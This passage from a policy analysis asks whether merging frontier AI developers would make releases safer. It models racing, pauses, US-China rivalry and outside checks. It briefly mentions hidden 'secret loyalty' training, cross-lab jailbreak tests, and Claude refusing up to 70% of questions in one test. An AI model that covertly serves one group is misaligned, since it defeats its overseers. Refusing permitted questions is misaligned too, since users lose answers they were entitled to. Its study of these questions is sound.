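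Funders can also reward haste, because they can see a launch more easily than an accident that testing prevented. If six months of testing finds nothing, a budget committee cannot tell whether the model was safe all along or the tests were poor, but it can watch a demonstration of a new model. With no competing project for comparison, the committee may rely on demonstrations even more. An early release can then win managers and staff a larger budget while users and outsiders bear the risk. This argument rests on general reasoning about incentives, because no country has yet concentrated frontier development in one project whose budget anyone could study.

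Rivalry can continue inside a merged project. If three companies' research groups worked for one director, who promised that the first group to finish would lead work on the next model, they would be in much the same contest as before the merger. The winners would gain status and computing power, while a flaw in their model would also harm the other groups and the public. The director could end the contest by deciding in advance who will lead, but no company can end competition in its market. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, in which players tended to match a rival's carelessness, suggests that such a contest could spread carelessness between teams. The experiment is only an analogy, because the players had no common manager.

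Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, wrote in a letter that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) cites the letter as a sign that such pressures exist even at a developer strongly committed to safety. Anthropic had several rivals at the time, so the letter is little evidence of how much internal pressure would remain without them.

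Money that a project has already spent should not affect a release decision, because the project cannot recover it either way. But officials who approved a $50 billion training run may fear that canceling the release would make them look wasteful, and go ahead to protect their reputations at the public's risk. Delay is also expensive. According to Gan, one frontier lab's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, so most of that spending had to pay off in other ways, chiefly through future models. Anthropic has warned that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that does not suit them. None of this shows that any developer has released a model early to justify past spending.

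The last reward is power. Whoever controls a model much better than any other could use it to gain influence over markets, elections or the armed forces, and everyone subject to that influence would bear the risk. Forethought argues that a single project could more easily hide a secret loyalty (training that makes a model covertly serve one person or group) because few outsiders would have the skill to detect it. The evidence is again theoretical. Unlike the other rewards, power gives leaders a reason to use a model early themselves but delay selling it to others.

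### When a lone developer releases and when it tests

Choi and colleagues use a two-period model to analyze when a sole developer releases its AI. The developer can release it immediately or spend the first period testing it. The AI is unsafe with probability *λ*. Testing detects an unsafe AI with probability *β* and never rejects a safe one. Releasing the AI reveals for certain whether it is safe, and the developer can withdraw it after an accident.

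Suppose a developer has an AI with a 20% chance of being unsafe. If it is safe, it earns the developer $1 billion in each period and gives customers another $1 billion in benefits. If it is unsafe, it causes $16 billion of harm, of which the developer pays $4 billion. Tests catch 75% of unsafe AIs.

If the developer releases immediately, it has an 80% chance of earning $2 billion over the two periods and a 20% chance of paying $4 billion, for an expected profit of $800 million. If it tests first, it has an 80% chance of earning $1 billion in the second period and a 5% chance of missing a flaw and paying $4 billion, for an expected profit of $600 million, so it releases immediately. For society, an immediate release is worth nothing on average, because the expected benefit and harm are both $3.2 billion, while testing first is worth an average of $800 million.

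The developer is too hasty here because it receives half the benefit of a safe AI but pays only a quarter of the harm from an unsafe one. Choi and colleagues show that this comparison generalizes. Let *C* be the customers' benefit as a multiple of the developer's profit, *D* the total harm and *L* the developer's liability. A sole developer is too willing to release if *D*/*L* is greater than 1 + *C*, and too reluctant if it is smaller. The right liability is *D*/(1 + *C*), or $8 billion in this example.

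Making the developer pay for all the harm would therefore make it too cautious. If its liability were $16 billion and the chance of an unsafe AI were 10%, it would expect to gain $200 million from an immediate release and $500 million from testing first, so it would test. But society would gain $2 billion from an immediate release and only $1.4 billion from testing first.

For a catastrophe, however, liability is probably too low. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and a government project might pay nothing, leaving its leaders to face only political consequences. *D* could be hundreds of times *L*, but the benefit to customers is unlikely to be hundreds of times what the developer earns.

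Weak tests are another reason to release early. When both periods count equally, testing first is worthwhile only if the tests catch more than half of unsafe AIs. Below that level, the developer either never releases the AI or releases it immediately and learns from public use whether it is safe. In this model, society would make the same choice between testing and releasing, because an early release provides useful information and the damage stops when the developer withdraws the AI. The information has no such value if the developer cannot withdraw the AI, for instance because people have downloaded the weights, or if the first accident is irreversible.

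### How a competitor changes the timing

With two developers, Choi and colleagues find the familiar race. Suppose a safe AI is worth $1 billion per period to the whole market, an accident costs the same amount in liability, and there is a 52% chance that both developers' AIs share a flaw. Tests are perfect, and a developer that releases alone in the first period keeps 80% of the market in the second. These are the expected profits:

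| First-period decision | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | $240 million | $240 million |
| A releases, B waits | $344 million | $96 million |
| Both release | $220 million | $220 million |

Each developer does better by releasing, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both waited. In this case, a merged company would earn $480 million by waiting and $440 million by releasing immediately, so it would wait, as supporters of centralization hope.

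But competition can delay a release, because a developer can wait to see what happens to its rival. Suppose there is a 60% chance that both AIs share a flaw, tests catch only 60% of flaws, and going first brings almost no lasting advantage. Under Choi and colleagues' formulas, a developer that released alone would expect to earn roughly nothing. It would pay for any accident itself, and if its AI turned out to be safe, the rival would enter the market knowing this and take half of it. If both wait and test, each can expect about $8 million, so both wait.

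A sole developer in the same position would release immediately. It would expect $200 million from doing so and $160 million from testing first, because it would keep all the profit from what it learned. Merging the two developers would therefore lead to an earlier release.

Choi and colleagues call the competitors' hesitation "insufficient entry" because it can lower their combined profits. But the public might prefer that they hesitate. When the potential harm is very large and the two periods matter about equally, society does best if nobody releases in the first period. Whether competitors race or wait depends largely on the value of being first. They are more likely to race if the advantage is large, and more likely to wait for each other if it is small and the danger is considerable.

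### How much a lone developer spends on safety

Releasing later does little good if the developer does not use the time to find and fix flaws. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a market in which one provider sells access to an AI model and several competing firms build products with it. A centralized industry could look like this, with one project training the models and many companies adapting them. Both the provider and the firms can pay for additional safety training.

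In the main version of Tsoy's model, firms bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its competitors, so firms generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. With five firms selling fairly similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a small reduction in one firm's accident costs raises its own profit by about 3.7 times as much as the industry's, and the difference comes out of its rivals' profits.

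The provider has no such contest to win and benefits from safety only because it can charge more for a safer model, at a price it negotiates with each firm. If $1 million of safety training would save the firms $3 million but the provider could recover only 30% of those savings, it would receive $900,000, which is less than the training costs, and would not do it. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do the training, but they negotiate separately.

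The provider has one advantage because a single improvement to its model helps every firm. It invests more as it supplies more firms, and may invest so much that the firms spend nothing themselves. Competition among the firms lowers their profits and can reduce total spending on safety, though its effects are mixed.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the main analysis does not compare one provider with several, so the paper cannot show that merging frontier developers would reduce their spending on safety. It does suggest that competition among the companies that use a model would not fully replace the incentives of the project that trains it, especially for flaws that only that project can fix.

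A monopolist may also misjudge how much safety its customers want. Spence (1975) argues in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* that a company deciding whether to improve its product looks at how much more it can charge without losing its least committed customers. That price increase does not show how much the improvement is worth to committed customers, who would have bought the product anyway.

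Suppose a safer model costs an extra $3 per subscriber. Casual users, who are close to canceling, value the improvement at $1, but hospitals and banks value it enough to bring the average to $5. If the monopolist charges everyone the same price, it can raise that price by only $1 before the casual users leave, so it does not make the improvement. If the least committed customers were instead the most worried about safety, the monopolist might spend more on it than the average customer thought worthwhile.

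A regulator would need to know the average value buyers place on safety, which Spence describes as difficult to determine. In a competitive market, a rival could offer hospitals a safer model at a higher price, and its sales would give some evidence of that value. A monopolist could offer two versions itself, but it would have less reason to. Neither arrangement solves the problem of catastrophe, which could also harm people who buy nothing from the developer and so have no influence on its prices.

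### Why a monopolist might wait too long

A counterargument is that a monopolist has unusually strong reasons to be patient. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argues that a monopoly under a responsible developer would be better than "breakneck competition" because it would give society time to understand and regulate AI. A small number of developers may also be easier to monitor.

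A company with no rivals loses no market share by waiting, which removes the largest part of the hurdle Gan calculates for competing developers.

A developer with no domestic rival also has more to lose from an accident. Suppose three companies each expect $300 billion in future profits, and an accident at any one of them would lead the government to shut down the whole industry. Each company would consider only its own $300 billion, whereas a merged company would consider the full $900 billion.

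A new model may add little to a monopolist's income. If its current model earns $10 billion a month and the next would earn $12 billion, releasing the new one adds only $2 billion a month. A newcomer with the same model could take business from the incumbent and might gain several times as much. The monopolist can therefore keep testing the new model while still earning income from the old one.

Growing computing power further reduces what a lab loses by waiting. In Gan's single-lab scenario, computing power quadruples every year, so a lab that starts a year late can follow the original research schedule with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. The lab could also take computing power from customers. Gan calculates that doing so early in the takeoff period could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any advance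 in capability, if customers gave up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received in that period. A monopolist would probably keep most of those customers, whereas a company with rivals might lose them.

For these reasons, a monopolist might release too little. It could keep its best model to itself, or sell a weakened version to customers who would not pay the full price. Patients, scientists and small companies would then miss out on benefits, even if the best model were safe.

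The reply is convincing for a private company whose owners expect to hold their shares for decades and would lose heavily from an accident. It is weaker for a government project, because the officials who decide on a release do not own the project's future profits and may leave office within a few years. Even the private company protects only its own $900 billion, so it would reject some delays that the public would want.

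A monopolist's patience also applies mainly to sales. A company that earns well from its current model might withhold the next one from customers for longer than it should, perhaps a year. Its own staff might still use the new model from the first day to build a successor, which may be too early.

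## How merging domestic projects changes the race with foreign rivals

A monopolist can take its time only as long as nobody abroad can overtake it. Supporters of merging the American AI companies reply that the merged project would be so far ahead of China that it could stop and work on safety. Whether this argument holds depends largely on how China responds.

### How a merger could buy time

A merged project could use all the companies' chips for one line of research, but in Gan's model of the takeoff period, a lab has to quadruple its research computing power to double its pace. Three equal companies that merged would therefore advance about 1.7 times as fast as each did alone (the square root of 3). Gan does not model such a merger, but the same formulas imply that the takeoff period would shrink from 18 months to about 12.5. If the foreign rival did not speed up, the merged project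 would add up to five and a half months to its lead.

The project could then spend those months on a pause. Forethought considers a pause most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), when AI first threatens human survival. If the project paused there for five and a half months, it would finish no later than the separate companies would have, but would have spent more of its time studying the most relevant models. The timing matters a lot in Gan's scenario, where three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months if development runs at full speed.

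A pause can also last longer than the lead, as Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains. Suppose a rival is 60 points behind on some scale of capability and gains 10 points a month, which puts it six months behind. Of those 10 points, 8 come from copying the leader's discoveries and 2 from the rival's own research. Once the leader stops, the rival has less and less left to copy, so it slows down as it approaches. The time it needs to catch up is:

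*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*

Here *u* is the ratio of the rival's progress from copying to its progress from its own research when the leader stops, and *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. In the example, *u* is 8/2, or 4, and *δ* is 8/60, or 13.3%, so the rival needs about 12 months to catch up. A rival that relied entirely on its own research, at a constant 10 points a month, would need only six months. Gan reports similar estimates from the AI Futures Project, which puts the leading country four to eight months ahead and expects the rival to need about a year to catch up if the leader halts.

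The pause also has to make AI safer. In Gan's scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research computing power to safety work, the chance falls to 29%. That figure assumes the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff, perhaps because it can then defend everyone against the other country's AI. If the rival's program stays dangerous until it also completes the takeoff, the pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%.

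A year is much less time than a project without foreign rivals would take. In Gan's model, a sole developer spreads the takeoff over 69 months and faces a 6% chance of catastrophe, but at that pace a foreign rival would overtake it after about 13.6 months. If the developer must hold a steady pace that keeps its lead, the pace selected in the model leaves a 57% chance of catastrophe, and the rival's AI accounts for 33 of those percentage points.

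Badly timed caution could even increase the risk. In the same scenario, a cap on monthly risk lowers the chance of catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% if there is no rival. With a rival racing, the cap raises the worldwide chance from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down most near the end, letting a less careful rival catch up when AI is most dangerous. The scenario is illustrative, but it shows why a project with a foreign rival can't simply behave like a monopolist.

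### How the lead could disappear

A rival such as China could respond to an American merger by merging its own AI developers and pooling their computing power. Both countries would then speed up, and the American lead might stay the same, or shrink if China merged its companies more efficiently. Both would reach dangerous capabilities sooner, with no extra time to pause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

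The merged project might also be slower than one would expect from its computing power. Forethought expects more bureaucracy and possibly less innovation, since fewer independent teams would try new ideas. If these problems cut research productivity by 40%, three merged companies would advance only about 4% faster than each did before. China might also try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

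Theft could remove the lead much faster. A rival that stole the project's model weights could catch up almost at once if it had the skill to run and improve the model. Forethought thinks a single project would be harder to steal from but a more attractive target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five levels of security, of which only the highest can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies generally rate a 2 or 3, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think quick fixes are very unlikely to raise them to 4 or 5 within a few months.

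Better security could make catastrophe much less likely if the project achieved it. In Gan's scenario, if the rival copies the leader's discoveries at half the rate, it needs about 15 months to catch up instead of 12. If the leader uses the extra time to pause longer, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%.

Finally, the project might have a lead but be unable to use it to slow down, because a president who ordered a pause would seem to be giving up the reason for the merger. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has acknowledged a similar constraint on separate companies, saying that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

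Forethought is unsure whether merging American projects would increase or reduce racing between the US and China. Its best guess is that racing would intensify, because China would speed up and try harder to steal the model weights. Forethought does not test this prediction against evidence of how China has responded to American programs.

### One project on each side

Gan's delay hurdle gives a rough idea of how much a merger could help if a foreign rival remained. Gan derived it for competing domestic labs, so applying it to two countries goes beyond the model's original purpose. The model also assumes the labs are equals and leaves out the effect of pooling their computing power.

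With three American labs and one Chinese lab competing, the hurdle is 10.6% a month. If the American labs merge, two competitors remain and the hurdle falls to 5.0%. That is a large improvement, but it is still 20 times the 0.25% hurdle for a worldwide monopoly.

The merger could also raise the stakes. Companies compete for customers, who can switch to a better model later, whereas governments may believe that whoever arrives first will dominate the other militarily. If *κ*, the value of being early in Gan's formula, doubled from 7.5% to 15% a month, the hurdle for two competitors would be:

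2 × 0.25 + 15 × 1 × 3/5 = 9.5% a month

If *κ* rose to about 2.25 times its original value, the two national projects would be as reluctant to wait as the four labs had been, and nearly all the benefit of the merger would be gone.

A lead makes waiting easier, because a project that will probably win anyway loses less by waiting. Suppose the project is *L* months ahead. In Gan's contest, its chance of winning is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*κL*)), and a month's delay lowers that chance by about *κp*(1 − *p*). If the project still counts only half of the hazard it creates, it accepts the delay when:

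*V* ≥ 2[*r* + *κp*(1 − *p*)Π/(Π*p* + *B*)]

With Gan's values for the discount rate and the prize, this gives the following hurdles, in percent a month.

| Lead over the rival | *κ* = 7.5% | *κ* = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| 6 months | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| 12 months | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The argument about having a lead therefore has some support here, and a lead helps most when being early matters a lot. But even with a 12-month lead, the hurdle is about 14 times as high as it is for a worldwide monopoly. The table also assumes that the rival doesn't change its plans.

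### What happens when the leader pauses

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms that respond to each other continuously. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can race, pause or move at any speed in between. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than AI's top speed. There is no danger as long as neither firm's AI is more advanced than safety research can handle. Once either firm's AI passes that point, both face the risk of a disaster that would end all their profits.

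Suppose racing adds 20 percentage points to a competitor's annual profit growth, a racing rival subtracts 10, and safety research advances at half of full speed. If both competitors slow to the speed of safety research, each loses 10 points of growth from its own progress but regains 5 because its rival does less damage, for a net loss of 5 points. A competitor that slows down alone loses the full 10.

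If racing carries a disaster risk of 9% a year, both competitors are better off slowing down together, but neither gains by slowing down alone against a rival that will never stop. Racing and restraint are both stable outcomes at this level of risk, and which one occurs depends on what each competitor expects the other to do. Lasting restraint isn't stable if the risk is below 5%, and endless racing isn't stable if it is above 10%, because a leader then gains from slowing down even if its rival won't.

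When one side starts ahead and restraint succeeds, the leader slows or stops while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. The two then advance together at the pace of safety research. The follower hurries because a long wait would make the leader less willing to pause. This makes it hard to tell whether the follower plans to cooperate or to race forever, because it would race until it caught up in either case.

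In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that slows down and then finds that its rival won't stop earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the beginning. The loss is small, but a leader that expects its rival to keep racing will still race. For a government, slowing down might be much more damaging politically, since it would have to give up the lead that justified the merger. Under the lead argument, the pause ends before the rival catches up, whereas in this model both sides can stop racing because the rival catches up.

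Hidden progress makes restraint harder to maintain. Suppose each side can see only the models the other has deployed, and deployment comes six months after development. If a side doing safety research advances at half of full speed, a competitor that secretly races for six months gains a lead of three months of full-speed progress before the other side notices. The longer the delay, the more a competitor can gain by cheating. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough.

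If a merged project kept its best models to itself, China could take longer to learn of its progress, because public releases would reveal less. China might then assume the project was further ahead than it was. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal models could help, because a competitor that reveals its progress early gives its rival less reason to race.

### Why a shared danger may not deter either side

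In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about two states that are both ready to deploy AGI. Let *V* be the value of AGI to whoever deploys it first, *π* the chance that it is safe, *D* the damage each state suffers if it isn't, and *I* the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

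Deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected damage cancels out of the comparison, so a state prefers to deploy first whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, costs 10 to deploy and would cause damage of 200 if it failed. A state prefers deploying to letting its rival deploy if AGI is worth more than 12.5. But it expects to gain from deploying, compared with nobody deploying, only if AGI is worth more than 62.5. Between those values, both states rush to deploy even though each expects to lose from it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the damage doubles to 400, the upper limit rises to 112.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5, so the region widens as the potential damage increases.

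A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it believes the rival's AGI would have only a 70% chance of being safe, letting the rival go first adds 20 to the state's expected damage. That is twice the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. A merged project with an excellent safety team could therefore be more easily drawn into a rush to deploy than a careless one, especially if its government regarded the rival as reckless.

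The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the first state waits. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that holds back can hope to avoid war, so more destructive weapons give it more reason to wait. AI would be more like that if the rival also wanted to wait or could not yet deploy. Tan accepts that a leader could go back to weighing the advantages and disadvantages of deployment in the ordinary way if reliable monitoring showed that its rival was far behind. This supports the lead argument while the gap remains wide. Tan expects the opposite near the end of the race, because a state about to lose may deploy an unsafe system in a last attempt to avoid defeat.

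### Whether the prize justifies a race

Much of the case for racing rests on the belief that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series that reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and wrote that in the race with China "the free world's very survival will be at stake". If he is right, a merger that keeps the United States ahead could be worth considerable risk.

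Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would be enough for a country to dominate its rivals. A country with the thirtieth generation of some future AI might overpower one with the fifteenth, but not necessarily one with the twenty-ninth. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, which factories take time to build. A state might therefore need a very long lead, and theft or sabotage could prevent it from getting one. They concede that a small lead could grow quickly if each generation of AI made the next much easier to develop.

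They also argue that advocates of racing underestimate its dangers. Safety research might prevent an AI from pursuing goals its developers did not intend, but it would not stop a government from misusing an obedient AI or a rival from starting a war. Laws and international agreements could help with those problems, but a race leaves less time to develop them.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. One danger they discuss is preventive war. If the winner could dominate everyone else, a country about to lose would have a strong reason to attack first, and this danger grows as the case for racing becomes more convincing. A merger could add to the danger by making the American lead larger and easier to see. That lead allows the United States to slow down, but it may also persuade China that slowing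 down is too risky.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are less certain that a country would attack. Its leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's program, and bombing a nuclear power's data centers would be extremely dangerous. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw its rival's AI improving very quickly.

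### What the rival would have to do

The disagreement is partly about whether China would race whatever the United States did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing with a set of payoffs. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff from a mutual race to 1 to reflect its dangers. A country whose rival races still does better by racing, since it gets 1 instead of 0, and they are unsure what a country should do if it were certain its rival would race. Their case against racing depends mainly on the claim that a country can influence what its rival does. That case would be much stronger if a mutual race were worse than losing, as it could be if the race led to human extinction.

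In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, a merger that the American government presents as a bid for dominance could provoke China to start racing. If China is going to develop AI as fast as it can anyway, a merger would provoke little additional racing, and an American lead would be more valuable. China still has dozens of companies producing competitive models, so a decision to combine the leading ones or pool their chips after an American merger would be some evidence that China was matching the move.

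How long the United States could pause also depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. In Gan's main scenario, copying accounts for 81% of China's initial progress, but that figure comes from fitting the model to assumed catch-up times, not from measuring Chinese research. If it is roughly correct, an American pause would also slow China, and a six-month lead could allow a pause of about a year without any agreement. If China relies mostly on its own research, the same lead would allow a pause of only about six months, and less if the pause began after China had added more computing power.

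## Which outside checks on a release disappear with the competitors

A lead over foreign rivals gives a merged project time to fix a dangerous model, but that time is useful only if somebody notices the danger. The project's staff may miss it, or their managers may decide to release the model anyway. An outsider could stop the release or force the project to withdraw the model, but many of the people best able to judge a frontier model work for competing developers.

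### Access, skill and power

To check a release, an outsider needs access to the evidence, the skill to interpret it and the power to make the developer respond. The evidence could be test results, internal documents or the model itself. The power could be legal, or it could be the ability to embarrass the company or take away its customers.

An outside check achieves little if it lacks access to evidence, the skill to interpret it, or the power to block a release. Suppose a regulator can block any release and has a 90% chance of obtaining the evidence of a flaw, but only a 20% chance of understanding it. The regulator would stop 18% of flawed releases. Perfect access would raise that to only 20%, while doubling the regulator's skill would raise it to 36%.

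A merger can leave outsiders less skilled at checking a release, even if the law doesn't change. Regulators, journalists and independent testers all rely on people who have worked on frontier models, and after a merger nearly all of those people would work for the same company.

### What rival developers can find

Rival developers have the skill to recognize flaws in each other's models and a motive to expose them. But they can usually test only what a developer has released, and they cannot order anyone to fix the flaws they find.

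In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed. OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude models were good at protecting hidden instructions but worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In some tests of factual accuracy, Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements. Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

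OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities, so the exercise may have revealed few new problems. OpenAI may have benefited mainly from the unfamiliar tests, some of which covered situations it had not concentrated on. Both companies also tested models that the public was already using, so the tests came too late to prevent their release.

A single project, private or public, would have no domestic competitors to test its models and publish the results. Two of its teams could test each other's models, but their director would decide what to publish. Chinese developers could still test anything the project released, though American officials might dismiss their findings as propaganda.

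### Competing to look safer

Forethought argues that competition can also improve safety. Developers may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and may build safer models if customers want them and can tell the difference.

A developer that falls short of its rivals' standards can face public criticism. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests, Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that other developers customarily publish a system card, a document explaining how they tested a model. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reported that Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless". The criticism carried weight because other companies had published such documents. A sole developer could stop publishing them without breaking with any industry custom.

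Outside groups can also compare developers by grading them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, gave Anthropic a C+ for safety and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. The institute could still grade a sole developer, but that developer would not lose customers to a better-graded competitor.

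However, the institute also found that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. Competition has evidently not been enough to keep standards rising. A company that wants to look safer than its rivals may only need to be slightly better, and in this case a C+ was enough for first place. Forethought is unsure whether competition raises safety standards more than it lowers them.

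### Customers, insurers and investors

Customers have some access to a model because they use it, and large companies can hire experts to test it, but their power over the developer comes from being able to switch to a competitor. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, argues that corporate buyers will tend to prefer the safer of two equally capable models, and that insurers and company boards will examine the risks before approving either. This check requires competing models that differ in safety. Frazier concedes that having many developers may also increase the chance of the worst outcomes, such as humans losing control of an AI or criminals stealing one.

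If only one project remained, customers would lose most of their power. They could switch between companies that sell adapted versions of its model, but a flaw in the original could remain in every version. They might still refuse to buy any version, which would hurt a private monopoly, but a state project funded by taxes could keep its budget even if it lost every customer.

Insurers have a financial reason to learn which models cause accidents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that insurers could offer better terms to businesses that choose models with independent safety audits. If there were only one model, insurers could not reward a safer choice or compare accident rates. One flaw could also lead to claims from all their customers at once, so they might refuse to cover AI accidents at all.

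Investors can sell their shares in a careless company and put the money into a competitor. Investors in a private monopoly could still sell, but they would have no safer developer to invest in. A state project would have no private shareholders, and the government would probably pay for accidents from public funds instead of buying insurance. Neither investors nor insurers would then have a reason to examine the project's safety record.

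### Evaluators, courts and the press

Independent evaluators test models without building competing ones. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users at the end of 2025, and the rest depended on developers' goodwill for their additional access. Some evaluators also depended on developers for funding.

A merger would increase that dependence. An evaluator that offends one of five equally large clients could lose 20% of its revenue, while one that offends its only client could lose all of it. Brundage and colleagues cite the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. A private monopoly could drop an evaluator that published embarrassing findings. A state project could do the same by denying the evaluator's staff security clearances. But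 a legislature could guarantee evaluators funding and access by law, which would give them better access than most have now.

Courts can force a company to hand over documents and pay damages, though usually only after someone has been harmed. Judges rely on expert witnesses, and after a merger most people with recent experience of frontier models would have ties to the defendant. Courts also often judge whether a company was careless by comparing it with others in its industry, and a sole developer would have no peers. Even so, courts would keep much of their power over a private monopoly. They have less power over a state project, because people can sue the US government only where it has consented, and the government can ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets.

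Journalists can change a company's behavior through publicity, but they rely on insiders for information and on outside experts to interpret it. OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy only after journalists revealed that the policy severely restricted criticism of the company, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). After a merger, a reporter might still obtain an alarming test result but struggle to find an independent expert who could explain it. The source would also take a bigger risk at a state project than at a private company, because leaking classified information may lead to prison and not just the loss of a job.

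### A government that promotes what it regulates

Unlike rivals, regulators can have the legal power to inspect a model and block its release. A private monopoly might weaken that power in practice. Officials may hesitate to penalize the country's only supplier of frontier models, and Frazier warns that officials and companies collude more easily in a concentrated industry.

A state project creates a further problem because the government that built the model and wanted it to succeed would also decide whether it was safe. An official who blocked a release could delay a program that the president had promised to finish, or embarrass the minister who funded it.

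Part ownership can create a milder version of the same conflict. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6. It had also ordered Anthropic to keep its most advanced models away from foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended access to those models. OpenAI's proposal for a 5% government stake in the company became public only two days after the government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026).

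Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and a safety delay would lower its value by 2%. A government with a 5% stake would lose $1 billion, and a government that owned the whole company would lose $20 billion. As long as several developers remain, a company the government does not own can complain if officials treat its state-owned rival more leniently.

The Minerals Management Service, the US agency that regulated offshore oil drilling, had a similar conflict because it both enforced safety rules and collected revenue from leases and production. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, a national commission concluded that the service had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Bob Graham, the commission's co-chair, said the conflict "consistently led to revenue trumping safety", ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal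 Actions* reported.

The government then split the service into separate divisions. Graham and the other co-chair, William Reilly, thought this did not go far enough because all the divisions still reported to the same senior official. An AI safety office inside a national project could have the same problem if its head reported to the person responsible for the launch.

Statistical evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond oil. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018) found that, across a broad set of US federal agencies, those with more programs performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or companies, which left staff unsure about their priorities. The usual remedies have drawbacks. Telling staff to put safety first may lead them to neglect other goals, and separating the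 two missions can cause coordination failures.

The conflict does not make a disaster inevitable, and it may get too much of the blame afterwards. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017) challenges the view that competing missions explain the regulatory failures behind the Gulf oil spill, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Lack of skill also mattered in the Gulf. The public radio station KUNC (2011) reported Graham as saying that regulators were "consistently outmatched" and that their department lacked the expertise to enforce its rules. Giving the regulator a single mission would not have supplied that expertise. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, is a closer precedent for a state AI project.

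### What classification does to outside research

A government could classify much of a state project's work, which would make it a crime to share it with people without a security clearance. Secrecy is sometimes justified, because it can slow a foreign rival that copies the project's discoveries. Brundage and colleagues also accept that many details about safety and security should stay confidential.

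The same information can be useful to both a safety researcher and an attacker. A report on how users could get a model to help design a dangerous virus reveals a serious flaw, but terrorists could also use the report to exploit that flaw. An official could classify the report in good faith, and researchers outside the project would then not know there was anything to fix.

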